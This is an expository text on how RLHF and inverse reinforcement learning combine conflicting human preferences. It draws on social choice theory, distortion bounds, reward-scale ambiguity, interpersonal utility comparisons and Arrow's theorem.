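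Developers can also change the voting rule on purpose. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with other losses and proved that each one corresponds to a different classical voting rule. By Arrow's theorem, no rule of this kind can have every desirable property.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, and Borda treats each wording as a separate candidate. Suppose the developer's sample contains four paraphrases of A, one B and one C. C is now only a sixth of the sample, so A beats B, although no one's preferences have changed.

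*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding an output almost identical to an existing one can noticeably change the rewards learned by the standard fit. It also proves that a weighted version of the fit does not have this weakness. Each output's weight is the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output in the sample. Two paraphrases lie close together, so they share roughly the weight that either would have had alone.

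Their experiment used a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played all the annotators, who were of three types and cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, those about art did. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues say the test does not show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice. The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance between texts. A program may treat two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" as near-duplicates, even though a patient would see them as different.

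### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treated disagreement between annotators as one example of hidden context, any information that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. Other examples are the day of the week, an annotator's lapse of attention, and the annotators' instructions.

They illustrated the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Pell Grants help students from low-income families, but most of the chatbot's users are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose information about the grants has a value of −1 for each of 80 students, because it wastes their time, and +20 for each of the other 20. Its average value is +3.2, but 80 of the 100 students prefer a response without it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

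Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by average value if hidden context acts like well-behaved noise with the same distribution for every output. This condition resembles the assumption that demonstrators are like-minded. They also proved that without some such assumption, no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

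They also showed that when all outputs are equally likely, an output's Borda score is its average percentile across people's rankings. If two people rank an output last, their rankings count the same, even if one finds it unbearable and the other finds it slightly dull. This protects the group from a few people with extreme views, but it hides how much the grant information matters to the 20 students.

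Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each output a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output and predicts

P(y over z) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version gives a probability to each of several fixed reward levels. In both, the spread is meant to represent hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as labels accumulate.

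Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about chatbot answers. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. Pooling the halves hides which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers then scored pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

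| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

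The "cautious" rows score each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution. An answer that is very helpful but also harmful has a wide distribution, so it gets a low cautious score. Learning a distribution did not by itself reduce the preference for harmful answers, and both versions did worse than the single reward until they used cautious scoring.

The distributions also helped detect that something was missing. In the version with a mean and a spread, the outputs accounted for 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two sets combined.

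Real people supplied these labels, but the hidden context was a difference in instructions, not in values. Caution can also make things worse when the disagreement is between people. For the college chatbot, the lowest value in the distribution for the grant information is −1, its value to the 80 well-off students, so a cautious chatbot would leave it out too.

These results date from 2023, and later papers build on the idea. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several Bradley-Terry models whose shares depend on the prompt, which makes it closely related to multiple-intention IRL. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes another method that learns a mean and a spread, using datasets with several labels for each comparison. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) comes closest to testing such methods on disagreement between people. Its model can produce distributions with more than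 one peak, and did so more often for answers whose repeated human ratings disagreed more.

### How much welfare the labels can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how far a policy learned only from comparisons can fall below the best possible average value. They assumed that each person assigns every output a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between outputs by their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 2 means that people could get half the average value that the best policy would give them.

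All their results are theorems. If each person gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

once there are many possible outputs, however many people take part. This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. Less consistent people lose less because their inconsistency reveals how strongly they feel, as Barnett and colleagues found for teachers who share a reward.

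An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose that 20 people in 100 value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80 value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The 20 almost always choose A, and the 80 still choose it about 38% of the time because their preference against it is weak, so A wins half its comparisons. Each person values the other answers equally, so comparisons between those answers also split evenly. A has an average value of 0.2 and the others have 0.08, but the learner can't tell which answer is A because every pair in the data is evenly split.

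Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of the Borda count, and so of RLHF without a penalty for change, is at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β it is at least about β, which is twice the best possible. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. The reward fits the outputs that annotators compared most often and may be inaccurate for the rest. If the penalty stops the language model from producing the outputs the reward fits, the model has to choose among those for which the reward is inaccurate. This proof relies on a large mismatch between the outputs people compare and the ones the model is allowed to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match.

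Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound with or without the penalty. It aims for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons, without learning a reward first. For the hundred voters, it would always answer A, since a majority prefers A to both alternatives. Despite its better worst-case guarantee, it is not the better choice in every case, because B would still have the higher average if the 60 barely cared and the 40 cared a lot.

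The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole, so a small group can do much worse. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, gave an algorithm for services that know something about each user and can treat users differently. They proved that, given enough data, it meets the same bound in every group on a predefined list, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite output that the model is allowed to produce, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test using comparisons simulated from real people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this algorithm and 1.28 under Nash learning.

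### Rewards that reproduce the split

Another response is to keep several rewards and make their disagreements match the annotators'. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call a weighted set of rewards pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the rewards that favour one output equals the share of people who prefer it. No single ranking could be calibrated to the hundred voters, but a set that gives a weight of 0.6 to a reward ranking A over B over C and 0.4 to one ranking B over C over A would be perfectly calibrated.

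They proved that a small set is enough if some error is acceptable, since the number of rewards needed to bring the average squared error down to ε is proportional to 1/ε. They also proved that a developer can remove extreme outliers from the set without adding much error. But finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so in practice they add rewards one at a time, fitting each to the error that the earlier ones leave.

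They tested this with up to eight rewards on four datasets. Human annotators labelled three of the datasets, and the preferences in the fourth came from other AI models' scores. Two to four rewards were enough to match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single ranking could. A single ranking is a weak baseline because it puts all its weight on one side of every comparison. On a 60–40 split, its squared error is at least 0.16. A single Bradley-Terry reward, read as a probability, can predict 60% for that pair, but it fails when the vote shares across several pairs form a pattern that one reward can't produce, as with the hundred voters.

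A developer could use a calibrated set of rewards to show people several answers, to let each user choose a policy, or to pick a reward at random for each request. But the individual rewards need not match any person's preferences. Suppose half of one population ranks A over B over C, half of another ranks B over A over C, and the rest of each population holds the reverse ranking. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and half the people's favourite in the second. Comparisons that don't record who made them are therefore identical in the two populations, and a calibrated set might describe either.

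The same labels may not reflect different views. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous binary labels are not enough to distinguish lasting disagreement from noise, or from annotators who have no preference but must pick an answer. In the last two cases, a calibrated set would reproduce a division of opinion that does not exist.

Letting annotators abstain reveals how many have no preference. Measuring lasting disagreement takes repeated observations of the same person, as it did with the drivers and their obstacles, so the developer has to ask people the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves is half their measure of lasting disagreement. The gap is 48 percentage points if 60% of people always choose A and 40% always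 choose B, and zero if everyone chooses A with a probability of 0.6. They have tested the method only on synthetic data so far. Real annotators might remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random choices look like firm preferences.

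## Why separately inferred rewards cannot simply be added

Pooling combines people's records before the learner knows what any one of them wants. An engineer can avoid this by running IRL on each person's records separately, which produces a profile, a list with one reward function per person. IRL can't distinguish a person's reward from its double, but doubling one person's reward can change which policy is best for the sum of everyone's rewards. For this reason, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object to what they call the naive answer, adding the rewards and choosing the best policy for the total, as in the minibus example.

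### Ambiguities that cancel in the sum

Several different rewards explain the same person's behaviour, but some of the differences between them do no harm when an engineer adds rewards together. Suppose the learner adds a constant c to Ben's reward in every state. If runs never end, every policy's return rises by c/(1 − γ), which is 10c when γ is 0.9. All policies gain the same amount, so the best policy for the sum stays the same. (This fails when a policy can end the run early. In the puddle world, where a run stops at the goal, a large enough bonus on every square would make it best never to arrive.)

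Potential-based shaping is a more general change of this kind. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state with a high potential earns a bonus, and leaving it costs the same amount. Over a whole run the adjustments add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every term after the first cancels. (A state that ends the run must have a potential of zero.) The return of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any change other than shaping and multiplying by a positive number can lead to a worse policy, unless one assumes more about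 the environment.

The same cancellation happens when the rewards of a group are added. If the learner's version of each person's reward contains a different potential Φᵢ, the total return of every policy changes by the same amount, −Σᵢ Φᵢ(s₀), so the best policy for the sum does not change.

This holds only while actions keep their usual consequences. Suppose a left button leads to room P, a right button leads to room Q, P has a potential of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. A learner that attaches rewards to actions gives the left button a bonus of 9, then subtracts 10 for leaving P one step later, a penalty that discounting reduces to 9. If someone rewires the left button to lead to Q too, the button keeps its bonus, but no later penalty cancels it.

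*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a much stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Such a reward can fit the original environment perfectly and still give any value at all to actions whose consequences differ in a new environment.

### A change of scale does not cancel

Multiplying one person's reward by a positive number also leaves that person's best policy unchanged, but it can change the best policy for the group. Suppose Ann and Ben have to share one of three options. Ann's rewards for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and 0.6, and Ben's are 0, 1 and 0.6.

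| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ben multiplied by 4 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Z, the compromise, has the highest total in the first sum, and Y, Ben's favourite, has the highest in the second. Ben's own ranking is the same in both cases, with Y first. If the learner multiplies his reward by k, X wins when k is below two thirds, Z wins when k is between two thirds and 1.5, and Y wins when k is higher. Ben's choices are consistent with every value of k, so any of the three options can come first.

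An IRL program must still output specific numbers, and a convention in the code sets their scale. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for example, keeps the length of the weight vector at or below 1. Suppose Ann cares only about minutes of travel and Ben only about metres of walking, and a program rescales both weight vectors to a length of exactly 1. Ann's weight is then −1 per minute and Ben's is −1 per metre. If the engineer records walking in kilometres, Ben's weight after rescaling is −1 per kilometre. Each metre he walks then counts for a thousandth of what it did before, and the sum of the two rewards favours Ann's preferred route on almost every trip.

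### Why noisy choices do not supply the scale

How consistently a person chooses does not by itself reveal how strongly she prefers one option, even though a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. With β put back into the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that Ann chooses X over Y is σ(β × gap), where the gap is her reward for X minus her reward for Y. If she chooses X 73% of the time, β × gap must be about 1. She could have a mild preference and choose fairly carefully (a gap of 1 with β = 1), or care ten times as much and be ten times as erratic (a gap of 10 with β = 0.1). More observations would measure the 73% more precisely, but they would not separate the two explanations.

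Pitis (2026) argues in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices identify only the product of β and the reward scale, so a claim about the "right" β is vacuous until someone fixes that scale. Statisticians deal with this by choosing a value. For example, *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) fixes the size of the noise instead of estimating it, because multiplying the noise and the utility weights by the same number doesn't change any choice probability.

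Fixing β is harmless when there is only one person, but fixing the same β for everybody affects how much each person's preferences count in the sum. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a gap of 10, Ann in favour of X and Ben in favour of Y. Ann's β is 0.3, so she chooses X about 95% of the time, while Ben's is 0.1, so he chooses Y about 73% of the time. A learner that sets β to 1 for both infers a gap of 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben, so the sum favours X. Ben may be erratic because he is tired, reads the options in his second language or has trouble with small buttons, and none of these is a reason to give his preference a third of the weight of Ann's.

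Two results that look more encouraging rely on assumptions about β. Gölz and colleagues point out that many noisy comparisons from a single person would let a learner recover that person's utilities up to an added constant, but they assume the same β for everyone. Taking β as given, Skalse and colleagues proved something similar for Boltzmann-rational behaviour in an MDP, where only shaping and the split of reward among possible next states remain open.

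Both results also hold only if mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes another model, in which people err at the same rate in every comparison. If Ann picks the worse option 27% of the time under that model, her choices show which option she prefers but not by how much.

The same survey notes that estimating a person's β requires a calibration reward, meaning a task for which the learner already knows what the person is trying to achieve. An engineer could pay Ann and Ben £1 for each correct answer in a simple test to see how reliable each of them is. That would express both people's preferences in pounds. But if Ben is poor, a pound may matter more to him than to Ann, so the engineer would still need to know how much a pound matters to each of them to compare their preferences.

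Halpern and colleagues mention that the time someone takes to answer can also provide information about how strong their preference is, which the answer alone leaves out. A long pause could well mean that the person values the two options almost equally. But to compare Ann with Ben, the learner would also have to know how fast each of them usually reads and decides.

### A compromise depends on second choices

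Noise does help the learner compare the sizes of one person's reward gaps, because dividing one gap by another cancels β. If Ann chooses X over Y 73% of the time and X over Z 60% of the time, the gap between X and Z is about 0.4 times the gap between X and Y, so Z lies about 60% of the way up from Y to X. The learner needs this figure to judge whether Z is a good compromise.

If Ann is perfectly consistent, her choices don't reveal how much she values Z, just as an expert driver who always takes the good road doesn't show which of the other roads is worse. Suppose that she and Ben both value Z at 0.1 instead of 0.6. Ann still always takes X and Ben still always takes Y, but the sum for Z falls from 1.2 to 0.2, so Z is now the worst option rather than the best compromise.

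Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, a data source is good enough for a task if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer in that task. Ann's optimal behaviour passes this test for a machine that plans for Ann alone in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues studied one reward at a time, but their test can also be applied to a sum of rewards. The data then fail, because values of 0.6 and 0.1 for Z both fit all the data but lead to different decisions for the pair.

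A learner can infer more if Ann is slightly inconsistent, but it needs many observations. With β = 10, Ann chooses Z about 1.8% of the time and Y about once in 22,000 choices. From a thousand observations, the learner could estimate the gap between X and Z, but it would have almost no evidence about how much worse Y is.

Changing what is on offer would be quicker. If X is closed for the day and Ann takes Z, then Z is her second choice. The learner could then offer her gambles. If she is indifferent between Z for certain and a 60% chance of X with a 40% chance of Y, her utility for Z lies 60% of the way from her utility for Y to her utility for X. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured utility this way in their work on games. The method recovers a person's utilities up to a positive affine transformation, that is, multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant.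 It doesn't recover the multiplier, because Ben would be indifferent between Z and the same gamble whether his values were 0, 1 and 0.6 or 0, 4 and 2.4.

### Watching people in several environments

Closing X is a small example of a more powerful idea, which is to watch behaviour under different conditions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when this identifies a reward. They assume that each expert seeks reward but also places some value on varying their actions, with a number λ for how much. Such an expert is Boltzmann-rational in the sense of maximum-entropy IRL, with β = 1/λ. If the expert's policy is π, every reward that explains it has the form

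r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where T gives the probability of each next state. The function v can be anything, so there is one free number for each state. This is the shaping ambiguity again, with v in the place of −Φ.

Now suppose that a second expert has the same reward in an environment with other transition probabilities or another discount factor. The formula must give the same r for both, and that produces a set of linear equations in the two unknown functions v¹ and v². Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to an added constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. (Full rank is out of reach because no behaviour reveals the constant.)

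They tested the condition on a grid of 100 squares in which a move sometimes slips to a random neighbouring square. Two experts were enough when moves slipped 40% of the time for one and 20% for the other. Two experts with different discount factors on the same grid were also enough.

The theorem requires its "multiple experts" to share one reward, so they do not represent people with different values. Rolland and colleagues note that a single person who adapts to a changing environment would provide the same information. To apply the theorem to a group, an engineer would have to watch Ann in several environments, do the same for Ben, and solve the equations separately for each of them.

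Even then, the scale of the reward is undetermined. Multiplying r, λ and both v functions by four leaves every equation true and both policies unchanged. The theorem recovers Ben's reward up to a constant because it assumes his λ is known. Varied environments therefore remove the shaping ambiguity, which was harmless to a sum in the original environment anyway, but not the scale ambiguity, which determines whether the sum favors Y or Z. They are still useful because they reveal second choices and give the learner a reward it can use on a new map.

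Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments the learner sees. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward cannot be fully identified if the environment contains an exogenous variable, one that no one's actions affect. Ann may love calm days, but if she has no influence over the wind, this preference adds the same amount to the value of every policy she could follow, so her behavior does not reveal it. For the same reason, the preference does not affect which policy is best for the sum of people's rewards, unless the machine gains a way to control her exposure to wind, such as building windbreaks.

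Full identification of the reward isn't always necessary. In a windy grid with 400 states, four experts who faced different winds did not reveal the whole reward, but they revealed enough to find the best policy under any other wind distribution. Knowing the reward's features also helps. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the unrestricted reward was not identifiable, but it became identifiable once the researchers assumed it was a weighted sum of three features, including sales and the level of investment.

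### Putting everyone on a common scale

If behaviour doesn't determine the scale of each person's reward, an engineer can normalise the rewards, which means rescaling them to a common standard before adding them. One such standard assigns 0 to each person's worst policy and 1 to their best. Alamdari and colleagues rescale rewards this way, but it makes no difference to their methods, which use only each person's ranking of policies. When rewards are added, rescaling can change which policy has the highest total.

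Another way to put rewards on a common scale is to give them equal variances. *DARC* (2026) describes a method for choosing among a chatbot's candidate answers using several reward models, whose outputs may have different scales. For each prompt, the method subtracts each model's average score and divides by that model's standard deviation before combining the scores.

The two standards can disagree. Suppose there are four options, X, Y, Z and W. Ann's rewards are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both people's rewards already run from 0 to 1, so equal ranges change nothing. Equal variances divide Ann's rewards by 0.42 and Ben's by 0.5. (The table leaves out the subtraction of averages, which shifts every option by the same amount.)

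| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum, equal ranges | Sum, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.38 |
| Y | 0.1 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scaling Ann's and Ben's rewards to equal ranges selects Y, while scaling them to equal variances selects X. Ben likes half the options, so his rewards have a larger standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks them more. This gives Ann, who has one strong favourite, more influence. An engineer who picks equal variances has decided, probably without realizing it, that people with a single favourite should count for more than people who like many options.

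Both standards also depend on which options are on the list. Nobody prefers W to any other option, but if the engineer deletes it and recalculates the variances, the sums become 2.22 for X and 2.34 for Y, and Y wins.

Rescaling rewards to equal ranges has a worse version of the same problem. Suppose the machine acquires a fifth option, V, which gives Ann 0 and Ben −1. Ben's range is now twice as wide, so the rescaling halves all the differences among his other options. X then gets a total of 1.5 and Y gets 1.1. Adding V has made the machine choose X over Ben's preferred Y, even though it would never choose V.

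The best argument for equal ranges is that they treat people alike, much as an election gives one vote to a citizen who cares deeply and one to a citizen who hardly cares. That principle is reasonable for some decisions, but it is a poor one if Ann needs the room cool because of a medical condition and Ben finds 20 degrees slightly nicer than 18. Alamdari and colleagues also leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies, since dividing by a range of zero is impossible, yet someone with the faintest preference gets the same range as everybody else. When the true range is tiny, the division also magnifies any error in the inferred reward.

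### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Each normalisation sets the size of Ben's gain from Y relative to Ann's loss. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility, and they debated such comparisons long before anyone tried to infer a reward function. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists them among the open problems for machines that serve more than one person.

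Robbins (1932) made the classic case against such comparisons in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. Many English economists then believed that their science justified moving money from rich to poor, because each extra pound is worth less to a person who already has many, so a transfer raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted the premise for any one person but denied that it justified comparing two people. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, he argued, no test will settle it. A blood test, for example, would not measure satisfaction.

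He granted that people make these comparisons all the time, but thought they rested on convention. Western democracies, for example, assume for some purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of an inferior caste. We might find the claim hateful, but we could not refute it by observation. IRL has the same problem because it infers rewards from behaviour, and multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten does not change what that person does.

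Robbins did not recommend that governments give up such judgements. He wanted equality to be an open ethical commitment instead of a supposed scientific finding. In a passage from a 1938 comment, quoted by the free-market economics website Mises Wire, he described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and called most political calculations that fail to treat people as if they were equal "morally revolting". He began the comment, later collected as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by saying that his disagreement with other economists had very slender practical implications.

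John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, thought the sceptics had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's utilities. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) begins with the example of someone who has a ticket to a Mozart concert but can't use it. They will probably consider which friend would enjoy the concert most, which is an interpersonal comparison. Voters and officials make similar comparisons when they decide who should receive help.

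He also distinguishes comparing levels, as in saying that Ann is worse off than Ben, from comparing differences, as in saying that Ann would gain more from the ticket than Ben would. Adding utilities requires a common unit for differences but no common zero point. This is why an added constant did not change the decision in the example of X, Y and Z, but a factor of four did. A rule that favours whoever is worst off has to compare levels instead, so the constants matter for that rule.

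Harsanyi proposed that a single function V could, in principle, give anyone's utility from their resources and the personal characteristics that explain their tastes, such as genetic make-up, education and experience. He admitted that we know this function poorly and will make serious errors, especially about people from very different cultures, but he held that a wrong estimate can still be meaningful. He saw harder limits in cases like an obscure form of abstract art, where an outsider may be unable to tell whether its admirers greatly enjoy it or deceive themselves.

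An engineer could not learn V from behaviour alone, even with records of many people's choices and characteristics. Multiplying V by any positive number that depends only on a person's characteristics, such as ten for members of one caste, gives a new function that predicts every choice equally well. The engineer has to add an assumption, for instance that people with similar nervous systems feel pain about equally. That assumption is quite plausible, and most people rely on something like it every day, but it comes from biology and ethics, not from anyone's choices.

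Theorists have not found a way around this. Narens and Luce (1983) judged progress on the problem relatively modest, and *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) concludes that newer models still fail to compare the strength of different people's preferences, as one of Harsanyi's own models did. But *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) argues that rational ethics would have little or no substance left if nobody could compare utilities at all.

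Amartya Sen raised a different doubt, about what the numbers measure even for one person. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) summarises the objection by Sen and John Weymark that Harsanyi never showed that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which is inferred from choices between gambles, measures well-being. Ann's 0.6 for Z shows which gambles she would accept, but she might be cautious, and her true well-being from Z might be the square of this figure, 0.36. If the same is true of Ben, the total well-being from Z is 0.72, less than the 1 that X or Y would give. Ann and Ben would choose the same gambles on either reading, so in this case even an agreed unit for the utilities would not show that Z is best.

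Sen also suggested, in 1970, that comparisons can be partial. We can say that burning Rome lowered the total without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compared with another Roman's suffering. If a thousand Romans each lose 1 and Nero gains 1, the fire is an improvement only if his unit is worth more than a thousand of theirs. Choosing between X, Y and Z requires more precision, but not an exact figure, because Z has the highest sum whenever the multiplier on Ben's reward is between two thirds and 1.5. A friend who knew Ann and Ben well might be confident that it is, based on what they say, how they look when they are disappointed and what similar things have meant to other people. A program that has only their choices lacks this evidence.

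## Why inferring humanity's values becomes a social-choice problem

Suppose that IRL worked perfectly and a machine knew exactly how each person ranked every policy. When those rankings conflicted, it would still have to choose one policy. Choices like this belong to social choice theory, which List, in *Social Choice Theory*, defines as the study of collective decision procedures. Results from that field support the following argument:

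1. At best, IRL returns a profile of individual rewards.
2. Some actions affect many people who want incompatible things.
3. Choosing such an action requires an aggregation rule, which turns a profile into one collective ranking, reward or policy.
4. The profile does not determine which rule to use.

It follows that when people conflict, IRL alone cannot settle what a machine should do.

Some methods return less than a profile of individual preferences. A reward fitted to pooled data, for example, has already combined people's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss functions used in training as implicit aggregation rules, which developers often adopt without examining them as ethical choices. Pooling therefore applies an aggregation rule that developers may not have chosen deliberately.

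An aggregation rule can be as simple as tossing a coin, obeying the machine's owner or leaving everything as it is, since each of these turns a profile into an action. For many decisions the choice of rule makes no difference, because one policy is best for everybody and any reasonable rule would select it. Most of the controversy is about whether the profile itself determines which rule to use.

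### One profile, three winners

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff first removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Four of C's supporters prefer A and two prefer B, so A beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These results form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest win, A's over B, and B comes first.

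All three methods are well known and use the same complete, accurate rankings. An engineer who knows what every voter wants still has to choose a rule, and that choice determines the winner.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's preferences meets one natural list of reasonable requirements. If exactly one rule had met them, an engineer could have adopted it without making a further ethical choice.

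### Arrow's theorem

Three voters are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have to decide what their town should build on an empty plot.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Library | Car park |
| Ben | Library | Car park | Park |
| Cal | Car park | Park | Library |

Ann and Cal prefer the park to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the car park, and Ben and Cal prefer the car park to the park. Whatever the town builds, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Each person's ranking is consistent, so inferring the rankings more accurately would not remove the cycle.

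Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
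- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that with a finite number of people and more than two options, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place down to one for last, B gets 11 points and A gets 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins, although no voter has changed which of A and B they prefer.

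Groups can still make sensible decisions despite the theorem, because they can reject one of Arrow's conditions, which he called value judgements. An engineer who writes a rule before the data arrive has a reason to want it to work for every profile, which was roughly Arrow's reason too. But a rule for setting a thermostat doesn't need to work for every profile. Suppose each person has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of people, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the favourite temperature of the person in the middle wins.

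Independence has critics too. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would have required the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that Nader was relevant because he was on the ballot.

Each way of avoiding the theorem's conclusion requires giving up a different condition, and someone has to choose which one. We can't tell from Ann's, Ben's and Cal's rankings of a park, a library and a car park whether a collective choice should respect independence.

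### Adding the strength of preferences

Arrow's rules take only rankings as input, but IRL can sometimes learn how strong a person's preferences are relative to one another. In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include this information by giving each person i a utility function uᵢ, which assigns a number to each option. Independence then means that the collective ranking of options x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.

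Sen represented utilities that can't be compared between people by requiring the collective ranking to stay the same when each person's utility uᵢ becomes aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ. Here aᵢ is positive, and both aᵢ and bᵢ can differ from person to person. He proved that with more than two options, no rule satisfies both this requirement and Arrow's five conditions.

The proof adds only one step to Arrow's. Suppose Ann's utility is 10 for the park and 9 for the library. Multiplying both numbers by 10 and subtracting 90 gives 10 and 0, so both versions must lead to the same collective ranking. A positive affine transformation can turn any pair of numbers with the park ahead into any other such pair. Independence requires the rule to compare two options at a time, so the rule can use each person's utilities only to determine which option that person prefers, and Arrow's theorem applies as before.

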